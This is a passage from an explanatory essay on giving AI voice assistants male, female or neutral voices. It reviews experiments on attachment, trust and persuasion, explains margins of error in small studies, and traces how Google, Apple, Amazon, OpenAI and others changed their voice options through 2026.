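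The reviews are the weakest evidence here, because people may well start calling a vacuum "he" once they have grown fond of it. The car experiment avoids that problem by naming the car in advance. But Iris and Jasper are ordinary human names and Miuu is not, so people may have warmed to a human name rather than to a gender. A better test would have added a gender-neutral human name, such as Robin or Alex.

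According to Columbia Business School's press release *Hey Siri, I Love You*, Martin and Mason did try to separate gender from other human attributes. They also measured whether people gave their devices an age or a race, and gender was the only social category that made a device seem more human and increased attachment. This is good evidence that other human labels wouldn't have the same effect, but the comparison doesn't cover a distinctive manner or a sense of humour, which can make a machine seem human without suggesting a gender.

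Other research suggests that human-likeness matters in its own right. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) compared regular users of companion chatbots with non-users. In both groups, people who saw the chatbots as more conscious and humanlike also viewed them more favourably. This is only a correlation, and liking a chatbot could equally make it seem more human. Still, designers who want the benefits of human-likeness can try other ways to make an assistant humanlike before giving it a woman's voice.

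Some designers doubt that human-likeness is worth pursuing so hard. Deborah Harrison, the first writer of Cortana's personality, explains in Microsoft's *Building personalities for AI* that the team gave Cortana a definite identity partly so that the writers would know when it should sound apologetic and when confident. But she thought people mainly want such an agent to complete their tasks well. Her colleague Jonathan Foster did not want to build "life-like interaction models that are addictive". Attachment to a vacuum cleaner is fairly harmless, but greater attachment to a machine that can hold a conversation isn't clearly good for the user.

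Defenders can reply that people will gender a machine whatever the designer does. They do it with ChatGPT, and Martin found that participants turned even Miuu into a "he" or a "she". A designer who leaves gender out may be leaving it to the user's assumptions. This is a good reason to test what people hear, and perhaps to choose a gender deliberately, but it doesn't favour a female one.

Martin also sees an opportunity to weaken stereotypes, for example with a male robot that helps with nursing or a female one that does calculations. She points out that seeing women run companies or teach science reduces negative stereotypes about women. Whether machines have the same effect is as uncertain as UNESCO's prediction that they do harm.

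### A female voice on a mostly male team

*The Sound of Support* (Hwang and Won, 2024) describes a more specific case in which a gendered voice might help women. The only woman in a group often speaks less, and adding another woman can help. Hwang and Won wanted to know whether a machine with a woman's voice could help in the same way.

Researchers put 180 people into 60 teams of three, each with two men and one woman or two women and one man, and had them meet on Zoom. The analysis covers the 178 people who completed the final survey. Each team spent ten minutes thinking of ways to save water or energy, and fifteen minutes deciding which of five employees to promote. After every three turns, a voice agent added an idea or an argument. All the participants believed they were talking to an AI, but an experimenter was playing recordings of text written by ChatGPT. Every team heard a female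 voice for one task and a male voice for the other.

On average, the agent's gender made no difference to anything the researchers measured. Differences appeared only when they looked separately at men and women who were in the minority on their teams. Lone women came up with more ideas when the agent had a female voice, even more than women on mostly female teams. They also rated the female agent highest. Lone men had no preference between the voices, but they too produced the most ideas with the female one. The agent's gender did not affect whether teams agreed about promotions.

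This is a nice result because it concerns what people did and not just how they felt about the assistant, but it is fragile. Only 30 lone women took part, and each did the brainstorming task once, so about 15 heard each voice. Women who had experienced more marginalisation, who might need the support most, showed no clear benefit. The paper is also inconsistent about talking time. According to the abstract, lone men talked more with the male voice, but according to the results section, they talked more with the female voice.

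Hwang and Won left out a gender-neutral voice because they thought participants would waste effort trying to work out its gender. So the experiment can't show whether lone women did better because the agent sounded female or because it didn't sound like another man. The finding would justify trying a female voice in a particular kind of meeting, but not making every assistant female.

### Letting users choose

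The argument that people should be able to choose their assistant's voice doesn't depend on any of these experiments. If somebody likes a woman's voice, or finds a deep one easier to hear, it is hard to see why a company or a regulator should stop them from using it. Most voice assistants now offer both male- and female-sounding voices, according to Blakemore, so a user who dislikes the default can change it.

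In practice, many people don't choose their assistant's voice. Columbia Business School said in a press release that many Apple users might not realise they can change Siri's gender. The company that sets the default therefore chooses for many of its customers. Respect for users' choices is a good reason to offer a female voice, but a company that took it seriously would ask users which voice they wanted during setup.

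A majority preference also doesn't settle what the default should be. American students in Jones and Zellou's experiment rated a computer tutor as less competent when it had a Spanish accent, but few people would conclude that companies should give tutors American accents to suit the students.

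## The case for neutral or varied voices, and what companies changed

Companies can respond to UNESCO's complaint about female assistants in two ways. They can remove gender by giving an assistant an ambiguous voice and a name that no person has, and by calling it "it". Or they can vary gender by offering several voices and no longer making a woman's voice the default for everyone. A company can do both, but the arguments for each differ, and supporters of each have a good objection to the other.

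### Removing gender

An assistant is software, so any gender it seems to have comes from its designers or its users. If an assistant with a woman's voice leads people to associate women with service, giving it no gender prevents that for every customer, including the many who never open the settings.

Carpenter advised the team behind Q, a voice designed to sound neither male nor female. In *Project Q*, Carpenter argues that when every assistant sounds like a man or a woman, nonbinary people hear no voice that reflects them, which is a form of "symbolic erasure". This argument about representation does not depend on whether female voices harm women. It supports offering a neutral voice as an option more than it supports making everyone use one.

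Abercrombie and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which most participants preferred the idea of a non-gendered voice, either robotic or gender-neutral, to a recognisably male or female one. This is hard to reconcile with a survey Blakemore cites from the same year, in which most people wanted a female voice on their smart speaker. The people who chose a non-gendered voice were judging a hypothetical one, and they might have felt differently after listening to it for a week.

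The usual objection to neutral voices is that users will assign a gender even if the designer doesn't. Abercrombie and colleagues cite research in which listeners heard ambiguous voices as male or female, and they consider a genderless voice redundant if an assistant's other features still suggest a gender. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Seeking a choice of voices in conversational computing* reports that when Justine Cassell of Carnegie Mellon University designed an avatar of indeterminate gender and race for five-year-olds, the girls and boys each took it to be their own gender. Supporters of neutrality need not count this as a failure, because if people hear an assistant as being like themselves, nobody is learning that assistants are women. The objection would be stronger if nearly everyone heard an ambiguous voice as a woman's.

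Companies can also claim neutrality without designing for it. Amazon denied in its branding guidelines that Alexa had a gender identity, but explained in the same passage that "she has a persona". When Abercrombie and colleagues asked the three main assistants about their gender in April 2021, all three gave scripted denials, and Siri compared itself to "cacti and certain species of fish". Users still mostly called Alexa and Siri "she".

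### Offering more voices

Supporters of varied voices accept that people will hear a gender, but they don't want every assistant to have the same one. If about half of all assistants sounded like men, the word "assistant" would no longer bring a woman to mind, even if each voice was clearly male or female. Customers would also keep any benefits that gender cues bring.

Voices can vary in more than gender. Jason Mars, an African-American computer scientist who ran a start-up, told the same newspaper that his company's app sounded like "a helpful, young Caucasian female". He wanted to try other voices, but felt he had to sell the product first. He expected consumers to eventually become open to different voices, and thought companies would "probably stay conservative about it".

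The effect of offering more voices depends on who picks the voice. If a company adds a male voice to a settings menu but keeps the female default, most people will go on hearing a woman. Asking each customer to choose during set-up removes the default, but most assistants might still end up female. Microsoft's Derek Connell told the newspaper that both men and women preferred a young woman as their assistant "by a country mile". Assigning voices at random would reduce the share of female voices whatever people prefer, at least until they switch.

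Supporters of neutrality can object that even random assignment balances the voices only across the whole population. UNESCO worried about what people learn from repetition, and a household assigned a female voice still hears a woman take orders every day. A mixture of voices would help more if each person heard different voices from several assistants, such as those on a phone, in a car and at a bank. A choice between male and female voices also does nothing for the people Carpenter has in mind.

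Other critics think an assistant's voice matters less than the domestic work it was built to do. According to an article in The Conversation, the sociologists Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy argue that companies built assistants to do "wifework", the domestic duties that have traditionally fallen on wives. Wosk's chapter *Virtual Voices* reports that one of their proposals is to design assistants that get men to do more of the running of a home. By that standard, giving an assistant a man's voice is a small improvement, since it may not change who does the housework.

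### A neutral voice without an assistant

Q is the best-known attempt at a neutral voice. A group that included Copenhagen Pride and the creative agency Virtue launched it on 11 March 2019 at South by Southwest, a technology and arts festival in Texas.

Sound engineers recorded six people who identified as male, female, transgender or nonbinary, and tried blending their voices. According to Carpenter, the team then played versions to more than 4,600 people in Denmark, Britain and Venezuela who all described themselves as nonbinary. The listeners preferred a single human voice that the engineers had altered to a pitch between 145 and 175 hertz. Half could not tell Q's gender, and the other half split evenly between male and female.

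The agency says in its award entry on the advertising site Love the Work that a majority perceived the voice as neutral, but only half did. The even split among the rest is arguably the more useful result, because it means Q did not lean towards either sex. The choice of listeners also limits what the survey can show, because people who don't think of themselves as male or female may be readier than others to leave a voice's gender open.

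Dezeen's *Q is the world's first gender-neutral voice technology* reported at the launch that nobody had yet built an AI framework to use Q, though its makers hoped to hear it in voice assistants and metro stations. The award entry says more than 50 companies asked about using Q within the first month. It also claims a reach of 6.7 billion, most of the people on Earth, so its figures deserve some caution. Virtue and its partner Vice gave away the sound files, but neither Carpenter nor the award entry names a product that adopted them. Carpenter now describes Q as a proof of concept. Q did enter the policy debate quickly, as UNESCO's report cited it as an example of innovation two months after the launch.

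### Google's colours

Google was the first of the large companies to stop labelling its voices by gender. In July 2018, it labelled about eight Google Assistant voices by colour instead, for users of US English (Android Police, 2018). Google said it had assigned the colours at random.

A more important change came in September 2019, when Google announced a second Assistant voice for German, French, Dutch, Norwegian, Italian, Korean, Japanese, British English and Indian English (Ward, 2019, *New voices for your Google Assistant in nine countries*). New users in those countries had an equal chance of starting with a "red" or an "orange" voice. In a 2021 post for the Assistant's fifth birthday, Google explained that red was "traditionally female sounding" and orange traditionally male, and said it assigned one of the two at random when people set up its Nest home devices.

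The female voice still kept its lead for some time. Android Central's *Hear the rainbow*, a guide to the coloured voices, describes Red as the default, the voice in Google's advertisements and the most widely used. Some add-on services switched back to Red if they didn't support the voice a user had picked. In spring 2021, Abercrombie's team and NDTV's *Apple Updating Siri With 2 New Voices* still described the Assistant as female by default. Google's statement about random assignment doesn't necessarily contradict them, because it applied to people setting up particular devices, and someone who had been using Red on a phone since 2016 had no reason to notice any change.

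### Apple drops its default

Siri had a woman's voice by default in the United States from its launch in 2011. In Britain and Germany the default was a man's, according to Wosk. Apple ended this arrangement with iOS 14.5, iPhone software released on 26 April 2021. "Siri no longer has a default voice," Apple (2021) announced, and people would now choose one when setting up a device. Apple also added two English voices recorded by Black actors, giving American English two male and two female voices.

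Apple also replaced the labels "male" and "female" in Siri's settings with numbers, according to AppleInsider's *Siri gets two new voices, user choice at setup in iOS 14.5*. The woman's voice that Americans knew as Siri became Voice 4, the last on the list.

In early 2022 Apple added a fifth American voice to Siri, intended to sound less male or female. The Independent's *Siri has got a new, less gendered voice* reports that a member of the LGBTQ+ community recorded it, and that Apple gave no other details about the person. *iOS 15.4 Adds a New, Less Gendered Voice for Siri*, from Daring Fireball (2022), a weblog about Apple, described it as sounding slightly female one day and slightly male the next. Unlike Q, this ambiguous voice was part of a working assistant on an enormous number of phones. But people had to select it, and National Geographic noted that gender-free voices remained underused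 across the industry.

Apple's change also left some of Siri's femininity in place, since Siri is a Scandinavian woman's name. Apple asked users to choose a voice during set-up, so people who had already set up their phones presumably kept the voice they had.

### Amazon adds a man's voice

Alexa had only a feminine voice until July 2021, when Amazon offered American customers a masculine one. They could switch by saying "Alexa, change your voice". In the announcement, which was mostly about celebrity voices that cost $4.99 each, Amazon called the masculine voice "a new voice option" and did not mention gender.

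The same announcement introduced Ziggy, a new wake word (the word that gets the device's attention). The Independent's *Amazon finally gives Alexa a masculine-sounding voice* took Ziggy for the name of the male voice, but customers could use it with either voice. Users could now avoid both the woman's voice and the woman's name by making two separate changes. The default remained feminine, as Tom's Guide's *How to turn on Alexa's male voice* pointed out, and people had to change the voice on each speaker. Amazon added the option in India in February 2023, in English and Hindi, and this time described the voice as masculine (Amazon, 2023).

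Amazon changed the least of the three companies. Google and Apple stopped using a default voice for at least some customers, while Amazon left people who already had a female Alexa to look for an alternative themselves.

### What prompted the changes

Apple said the update furthered its "long-standing commitment to diversity and inclusion". Google said people enjoyed trying different voices and should be able to do so "without any labels". Amazon talked about customisation. None of them said a female default had been a mistake or that critics had persuaded them.

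Abercrombie and colleagues write that Apple's decision followed UNESCO's recommendation, and an article in The Conversation suggests it was a response to the backlash over Siri. Fortune (2021) welcomed Apple's statement but wrote that it didn't really address Siri's gender.

UNESCO published its report in May 2019, so it can't be the reason Google introduced colours in 2018, although researchers and journalists were already criticising female assistants by then. Apple's change came almost two years after the report and did just what UNESCO had asked for, so outside pressure is a plausible cause. Apple may also have copied Google, or its own staff may have wanted the change for years.

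Published research can't have guided the companies much, because there was so little of it. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) covered 117 papers gathered by late 2021. Six of the 14 theoretical papers discussed gender, but the reviewers listed it among the topics that researchers had studied too little. Of the 85 papers with human participants, 94% had recruited all or most of them in North America or Europe. Google had introduced random voices in India, South Korea and Japan in 2019, but only two papers had recruited mainly in India, one in South Korea and none in Japan.

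### The dispute over Sky

The next big argument about a female voice was over whose it was. OpenAI gave ChatGPT five voices in September 2023, including a warm female one named Sky. In May 2024 the company demonstrated a much more expressive version of the voice feature, and many listeners thought Sky sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson.

Johansson had played Samantha, the computer operating system that a lonely man falls in love with in the 2013 film *Her*. Wosk describes the character as "part helpmate, part companion, part perfect lover". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, encouraged the comparison by posting the single word "her" on the day of the demonstration.

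OpenAI withdrew Sky within a week. Johansson then said that Altman had asked her to voice ChatGPT the previous September, that she had declined, and that he had approached her agent again two days before the demonstration. OpenAI replied that Sky was the natural voice of another professional actress, whom it had cast before contacting Johansson, and that it had never meant the voice to resemble hers. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI could have hired somebody else first and still have liked the resemblance.

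ChatGPT already offered a choice of voices, so variety didn't address Johansson's complaint. Many people also disliked the flirtatious manner of the demonstration, which might have bothered them in a different voice too. According to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), OpenAI now uses only a fixed set of voices and has safeguards to stop the model from imitating a real person. These safeguards address the risk that a user gets the model to copy someone, but they wouldn't stop a company from hiring an actress who happens to sound like a film star.

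### The voices of 2025 and 2026

The assistants built on language models began with several voices each, and their makers mostly avoid the words "male" and "female". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, a help page from autumn 2026, lists nine main voices, including Cove, Juniper and Spruce but not Sky. It describes them by manner, calling Cove "composed and direct" and Maple "cheerful and candid". Phone users choose a voice before their first voice conversation.

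Descriptions of a voice's manner can still suggest gender. In *A Cracked Mirror*, models told to seem masculine wrote short, direct messages, so a customer may well guess that a "composed and direct" voice will sound masculine. A few of OpenAI's extra voices have more obviously gendered names. The Japanese ones include Himari, a popular girl's name, and the extra English voice is Bubbie, a Yiddish word for grandmother.

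Google used to label its assistant's voices with colours, but now names them after stars and plants. Its Gemini app has ten voices, and until 2026 the menu described four as "deeper", three as "mid-range" and three as "higher". Li reports in *New Gemini Live voices rolling out, Android widget gets Neural Expressive icons* that Google then replaced two voices and dropped the descriptions, leaving names such as Orion and Vega. People setting up Gemini for Home, the successor to Google Assistant on household devices, choose among ten other voices, according to 9to5Google. These have plant names and still come with descriptions that include pitch, such as "warm" and "deeper" for Yarrow. Most customers probably take "deeper" to mean much the same as "male". The number of Gemini voices also varies by language, according to Google's *Change Gemini's voice*.

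Anthropic also has people pick from a few preset voices when they first use voice with Claude. Anthropic's *Use voice mode* says the selection is limited to prevent voice cloning and impersonation, and doesn't discuss gender. The assistant's name is also a gender cue, since Claude is usually a man's name in English and stays the same whichever voice the user picks.

Amazon, by contrast, now labels its voices by gender. Alexa+, its newer assistant, has eight voices, four masculine and four feminine, according to Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ now lets you customize its personality*. Customers who miss the old Alexa can select "Feminine 2, relaxed", as Amazon's *Personalize Alexa's Voice Responses* explains. With these labels, Amazon is at least honest about what people will hear. Customers can also set a personality style separately from the voice, so a masculine and a feminine Alexa can have the same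 manner.

In June 2026, Apple announced sliders for the expressiveness and pace of Siri's voice. MacRumors' *Siri AI Gains Customizable Voice Expressiveness and Pace* (2026) noted that the first test version offered only American voices. A later test version of Apple's Mac software contained a hidden screen with 13 voices. Tom's Guide's *iOS 27 beta now lets you customize Siri's pace and expressivity* describes the options as male and female voices in various regional dialects. The expressiveness slider could affect how masculine or feminine a voice seems, but Apple presents it as a matter of taste.

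Companion products, meanwhile, have become more overtly gendered. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added Ani, a flirtatious animated young woman, to its Grok app, and it soon announced a male companion too. Gender is much of what customers pay for in these products, so neither a neutral voice nor a wider choice of voices would satisfy the critics.

### How far the change went

None of the main general-purpose assistants still comes only with a woman's voice. Siri, ChatGPT on phones, Claude on phones and Gemini for Home all ask people to choose a voice at the start. That is a large change from 2019, when UNESCO described a woman's voice as close to universal.

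It is much less clear how many people now hear a voice that isn't female. The last systematic comparison of default voices seems to be the one Abercrombie's team made just before Apple dropped Siri's default. Wosk reports a separate count in which Siri defaulted to a female voice in 27 of the 34 language settings that offered both male and female voices, about the same share as Abercrombie's team found. Neither count covers a product from 2025 or 2026, and the companies don't publish which voices their customers choose.

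Researchers could do a new audit fairly easily by setting up each assistant afresh in every language it supports, accepting whatever the screen suggests, and recording the resulting voice. Accepting the suggestion matters because a "choice" with one voice already highlighted works much like a default. The audit should also include smaller companies' products, since most of the assistants in Mooshammer and Etzrodt's 2022 figures had no male voice at all.

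Those who want female, neutral or varied voices disagree partly about values, but mostly about facts that experiments can test. The case for gendered assistants is stronger if a voice that suits the task makes people trust good advice more, and if people tell a female-sounding assistant things they would otherwise keep private, although a company could misuse either effect. The case against assistants presented as women depends on whether a female voice attracts more mistreatment than a male one, and above all on whether stereotype spillover happens. The case for a neutral voice depends on whether people can keep hearing it as neutral beyond the short time a questionnaire takes. If they can't, varied voices are the only practical alternative to a single gendered default.

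## Whether a gendered voice changes trust

In the largest experiment so far, with about 4,300 people, the gender of an AI's voice made no meaningful difference to how well it changed their minds. Some experiments, most of them small, have found that a woman's voice makes a machine seem trustworthy, as people who defend female assistants say. Others have found that people take a male-voiced assistant's advice more seriously, which fits the stereotype that men are more competent. There is better evidence that feminine assistants lose credibility on tasks that people associate with men.

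### Trust, reliance and persuasion

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate a machine. Goodman's *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust* (2024) uses a common definition of trust: the attitude that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Some experimenters ask only about competence, or about credibility, which covers competence, trustworthiness and goodwill.

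Reliance means acting on what a machine says. People tend to rely more on machines they trust, but a driver who distrusts a navigation app may still follow it through a strange city because they have no better option. Persuasion is a change of opinion, and it requires neither trust nor reliance, since a good argument can convince people who dislike its source. An experiment on trust, reliance or persuasion is therefore only indirect evidence about the other two.

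A voice that increases trust helps users only if the advice is good. Goodman cites a 2015 audit of 23 symptom checkers, programs that suggest what an illness might be and whether to see a doctor. The checkers listed the correct diagnosis among their top three suggestions 51% of the time and gave accurate advice on where to seek care 57% of the time. About a third of people who use online diagnostic tools don't then consult a clinician. Curșeu and Radu cite research in which people were more forgiving of errors by female virtual assistants than by male ones. Forgiving an assistant for playing the wrong song does little harm, but a patient who overlooks a symptom checker's mistakes may put off seeing a doctor.

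### Ratings of competence and trust

Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg, in *Gender Stereotyping's Influence on the Perceived Competence of Siri and Co* (2020), tested whether people think a male-voiced assistant is more competent. In June 2019 they told students at a German university that a box contained a smart speaker, and gave them eight requests to make, such as asking how old Barack Obama was. The box held an ordinary Bluetooth speaker, through which the experimenters played prerecorded answers in a synthetic male or female voice. The students called the assistant "Computer" so that its name wouldn't suggest a gender. To make it realistic, the experimenters had it fail to answer one question and get another wrong.

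Students who heard the male voice rated the assistant's competence at 5.33 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.85 among those who heard the female voice. The paper reports this difference as 0.59 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual ratings are spread), which psychologists would call a medium effect. But only 23 students were left in the analysis, nine with the male voice and 14 with the female one. The p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the voice had no effect, was 0.091. Most psychologists look for a value below 0.05, but Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg counted anything below 0.10 as significant. Their figure also seems to come from a one-sided test, which considers only differences in the predicted direction. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.17.

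This is very weak evidence for a claim that other researchers have cited. Jones and Zellou also credit the same two researchers with finding that a female-voiced assistant seems more likeable, but this experiment didn't measure likeability.

Another experiment of about the same size had the opposite result. In *Female Voice Agents in Fully Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Only More Likeable* (2020), 20 people rode in a driving simulator with four agents, which varied in voice gender and in whether they had a robot body. The female voices seemed more likeable, more comfortable to listen to and more competent.

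Somewhat larger studies have also had conflicting results. For *Gender and Style Effects in Voice Assistants* (2019), a master's thesis at Leiden, Polatoğlu had 93 adults try four assistants online, each male or female and friendly or assertive. Gender had no significant effect on how trustworthy or persuasive people found them. In *Gendered anthropomorphism in human–robot interaction* (2025), by contrast, people trusted a female robot more than a male one, with average ratings of 6.77 and 5.97 out of 9. But participants also saw the robots and rated their attractiveness, so the voices may explain little of the difference.

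Pitch alone doesn't seem to explain much about why people trust a voice. A systematic review, *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* (2025), includes three studies of voice assistants in service roles and calls their findings on pitch inconclusive. In one of them, a low-pitched voice with an artificial delay sounded more like a machine, and listeners trusted it less than natural speech. If the male voice in an experiment sounds more robotic than the female one, the experimenter could easily mistake the effect of the robotic sound for an effect of gender.

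### How much a small experiment can show

Experiments this small can be expected to give contradictory results, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose researchers randomly divide N people into two equal groups, play each group a different voice, and measure the difference between the average ratings in standard deviations.

Each group has N/2 people, so the standard error of its average (the typical error due to chance) is √(2/N). The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2/N + 2/N), or 2/√N. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error:

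margin ≈ 3.92/√N

The margin of error is 0.62 standard deviations with 40 people and 0.06 with 4,300. Suppose the standard deviation is one point on a seven-point scale and the male voice scores half a point higher. With 40 people, the true difference could plausibly be anything from −0.12 to 1.12 points, so the female voice might be slightly ahead. With 4,300, the plausible range would be 0.44 to 0.56 points.

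Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg's study had fewer than 40 participants, in groups of unequal size, so its margin of error was about 0.84. Its result of 0.59 is therefore compatible with anything from a modest advantage for the female voice (−0.25) to a very large one for the male voice (1.43). The robot study is considerably more precise. Judging by its statistics, it had about 130 participants, which gives a margin of roughly 0.34 around a difference of 0.52.

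When small experiments do find an effect, they also tend to exaggerate it. If a male voice raised trust by a slight 0.1 standard deviations, an experiment with 40 people would have to measure a difference of at least 0.62, more than six times the true effect, to reach significance. Only about 6% of such experiments would do so, and nearly a fifth of those would favour the female voice. If researchers publish only their significant results, the literature will come to consist of large effects, some favouring male voices and others female ones.

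This is another reason to be wary of the 1997 experiment by Nass, Moon and Green, because effects big enough to show clearly in 40 people should be easy to find again in a larger group.

Recruiting more listeners doesn't make up for using few voices. In *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (Hackney, Zangari and colleagues, 2026), 388 people rated synthetic voices made from recordings of four speakers, an introverted and an extroverted person of each gender. Listeners could hear the difference in extroversion between the female voices, but not consistently between the male ones. That might be true of men's and women's voices generally, or just of these four people. Hackney and colleagues acknowledge that, with one voice per condition, accent or speaking style could have produced the differences.

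Most of the experiments on trust use too few voices to show much about men's and women's voices in general. Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg, for example, compared one of Google's German voices with another whose pitch they had lowered. Testing thousands of students would have made that comparison very precise, but it wouldn't have shown much about other voices.

### When the task matters

Even a precisely measured average effect can hide differences between tasks. In *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine*, Videira and DeAndrea (2026) had people evaluate assistants that appeared male or female and did a stereotypically feminine or masculine task. They found no overall preference for female assistants. But assistants perceived as very feminine had the highest credibility on feminine tasks and the lowest on masculine tasks. The credibility of masculine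 assistants didn't depend on the task.

Statisticians call this an interaction, which means that the effect of one thing depends on another. These invented ratings out of 7 show the general pattern:

| | Feminine task | Masculine task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very feminine assistant | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Masculine assistant | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The feminine assistant scores one point higher than the masculine assistant on the first task and one point lower on the second. Both average 5, so a researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that gender made no difference. Moving from the first task to the second lowers the feminine assistant's score by two points and leaves the masculine assistant's unchanged. The interaction is the difference between those two changes.

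An interaction is harder to measure because it is a difference between differences. If each person gives one rating and the four combinations have equal numbers of people, the margin of error doubles to 7.84/√N. That is 0.12 standard deviations with 4,300 people and 1.24 with 40. Researchers can narrow the margin by having each person rate several assistants, but they still can't learn much from a small experiment about whether a voice suits a task.

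Part of the result depends on how feminine people perceived an assistant to be, which an experimenter can't assign at random the way they can assign a voice or a picture. People who see an assistant as very feminine may already hold stronger stereotypes, and those stereotypes could explain why they also rate it lower on masculine tasks.

If the pattern holds, a company could use it to justify a feminine assistant for a feminine job. For a general-purpose assistant, which has to do every kind of job, the pattern would favour a masculine persona, because that would carry no penalty in any of them. Choosing one for that reason would replace one stereotype with another. A less extreme option is to make a female assistant less emphatically feminine, because the assistants that scored low were those people saw as very feminine.

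Some findings don't fit the pattern. *Do Men Have No Need for "Feminist" Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which men and women both rated an AI finance coach most favourably when it had a female voice, even though finance is a stereotypically male subject and a female voice should have been at a disadvantage. Men preferred the female coach when it was less assertive, while women tended to prefer the more assertive version. The ratings concerned how well the coach met people's psychological needs, such as feeling competent and in control, so participants may have found it pleasant to deal with without thinking it knew more about money.

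Trust may also depend on whether the voice shares the listener's gender. Zhang, Yang and Robert (2025), in *Artificial intelligence voice gender, gender role congruity, and trust in automated vehicles*, examined cognitive trust (confidence in the car's abilities) and affective trust (an emotional bond with it). People trusted the car more in both ways when its voice shared their gender, but this helped less when the voice didn't fit the role they expected it to play.

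The University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI, 2025) also reports that drivers trusted an automated vehicle more when its voice matched their gender. Matching their age mainly affected their emotional bond with the vehicle.

If people trust voices of their own gender more, the effects for men and women could cancel out in a mixed sample, leaving no overall effect. No single default voice would then be best for everyone, which would support asking people to choose one during set-up.

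### Following medical advice

Goodman's doctoral dissertation at North Carolina State University, supervised by Christopher Mayhorn, is the most useful study on reliance. It also includes older people, whom the many experiments on students leave out. Of its 150 participants, 73 were 65 or over and 77 were aged 18 to 30.

Each participant used four voice assistants, which sounded like a younger man, a younger woman, an older man and an older woman. The assistants gave equivalent guidance on medical symptoms in six scenarios. After each recommendation, participants said how likely they would be to rely on it, then rated how much they trusted the assistant. Goodman adjusted the results for how trusting each person was in general.

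People could tell the voices' gender from sound alone, though they were less sure about age. They trusted the younger man's voice significantly more than the younger woman's, which seems to fit the stereotype that men are more competent. But they also trusted it more than the older man's, which a general preference for men wouldn't explain. The voice had only a small effect on trust and reliance, and Goodman found no consistent evidence of bias by gender or age. The study used only one voice for each combination of gender and age, so people may simply have liked that particular young man's voice.

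Goodman's null result from 150 people is more informative because each person rated several voices. Comparing ratings from the same person largely removes differences between generous and harsh raters, which usually makes the margin of error smaller. With two separate groups of 75, each hearing one voice, the margin would have been about 0.32 standard deviations.

Goodman's results are also hard to reconcile with the research on cars. Participants did not trust an assistant significantly more when they actually shared its gender and age, but for all four voices they trusted it more when they felt it was similar to them. Feeling similar might produce trust, but people may equally feel more similar to a voice because they trust it. A company couldn't count on gaining trust by offering every customer a voice of their own gender.

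This study measured reliance by asking people what they would do about symptoms they didn't have. Someone with real chest pain may pay much less attention to the voice, or much more. The robot study has a similar limit. Its participants said they were more willing to take on a challenging task with the female robot (6.83 out of 9) than with the male one (6.09). The difference is about 0.37 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.34, so the interval only just excludes zero. An earlier experiment in the same paper found a more robust effect in the same direction.

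### Persuasion by telephone

Political scientists have often found that women are less persuasive than men in conversation, though the evidence is mixed. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, gives two explanations. One is role congruity, in which listeners see defence and crime as men's subjects, and health care and aid to the poor as women's. The other is that men and women differ in their choice of words, pitch, loudness and pace.

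These explanations are hard to separate with human speakers, because even trained actors can't keep their speech habits constant through a live conversation. In text, researchers can at least change the gender shown. In *Perceived gender and political persuasion* (2023), people chatted anonymously during the 2020 Democratic primaries, behind avatars that sometimes misrepresented their gender. When men and women chatted with each other under their true genders, they had unequal influence. But women who appeared as men gained no influence, and may have lost some. If people's low expectations of women were the whole explanation, a male avatar should have helped. The paper suggests that people are less persuasive when their way of writing doesn't match the gender shown.

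Researchers can run the same kind of test with a voice by using an AI agent. Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and colleagues there and at Purdue University recruited about 4,300 American adults through the survey company Verasight in May and June 2025. They published the results in *PNAS*.

Participants first gave their opinions on government spending on national defence and on aid to the poor, two issues that divide Americans fairly evenly. For each, they said whether the spending does more good or harm, whether the government should increase or cut it, and whether it strengthens democracy. The researchers combined the three answers into one score. They then randomly assigned people within each gender and party group to balance men, women, Democrats, Republicans and independents across conditions. Half discussed defence and half discussed aid to the poor.

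The call lasted two or three minutes, according to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), an article in the Russian online newspaper Век. Software transcribed what the person said, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a reply, and a synthetic voice read it out. The agent asked for the person's view and then argued for the opposite one. Participants knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, though the agent didn't announce it during the call. Afterwards, the researchers measured participants' opinions again.

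Every agent used the same prompt, so the male and female voices argued in the same style. The team also used 14 voices with various accents, which is better than using one voice per gender because an odd or unpleasant voice would have affected only a fraction of the calls.

On average, the calls moved people towards the position the AI argued for. Whether the AI sounded like a man or a woman made no meaningful difference. People changed their views more about defence than about aid to the poor. Women also changed their views more than men did, but the researchers couldn't assign people a gender and don't claim that gender was the cause. Something else that differs between men and women, such as how firmly they held their first opinion, could explain this.

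### The penalty for female voices

*The Sound of Persuasion*, an earlier abstract of the same research, put more emphasis on the penalty for female voices that argued against gender stereotypes. That penalty matches Videira and DeAndrea's experiment, where the task made a difference only for the feminine assistants. It would put a woman's voice at a disadvantage on certain subjects even when the words are the same.

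The penalty was much weaker in the published paper. According to Век, female voices were sometimes slightly less persuasive when arguing for positions people associate with men. This result comes from an exploratory analysis of separate groups and needs further testing.

Exploratory analyses are useful for finding ideas but poor at confirming them. If researchers make 20 independent comparisons where no real difference exists, about one should look significant at the usual 5% level. Estimates for subgroups are also less precise because they include fewer people. In a quarter of a 4,300-person sample, the margin of error for comparing two voices is about 0.12 standard deviations, twice the margin for the full sample.

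Because the agent argued against each person's existing view, its position was not randomly assigned. It argued for more defence spending to people who had doubted the need for it, and against more spending to people who had supported it. Comparing male and female voices within either group is fair. But if the female voices did worse in one group than in the other, the cause could be the listeners' politics or the position the voice was defending.

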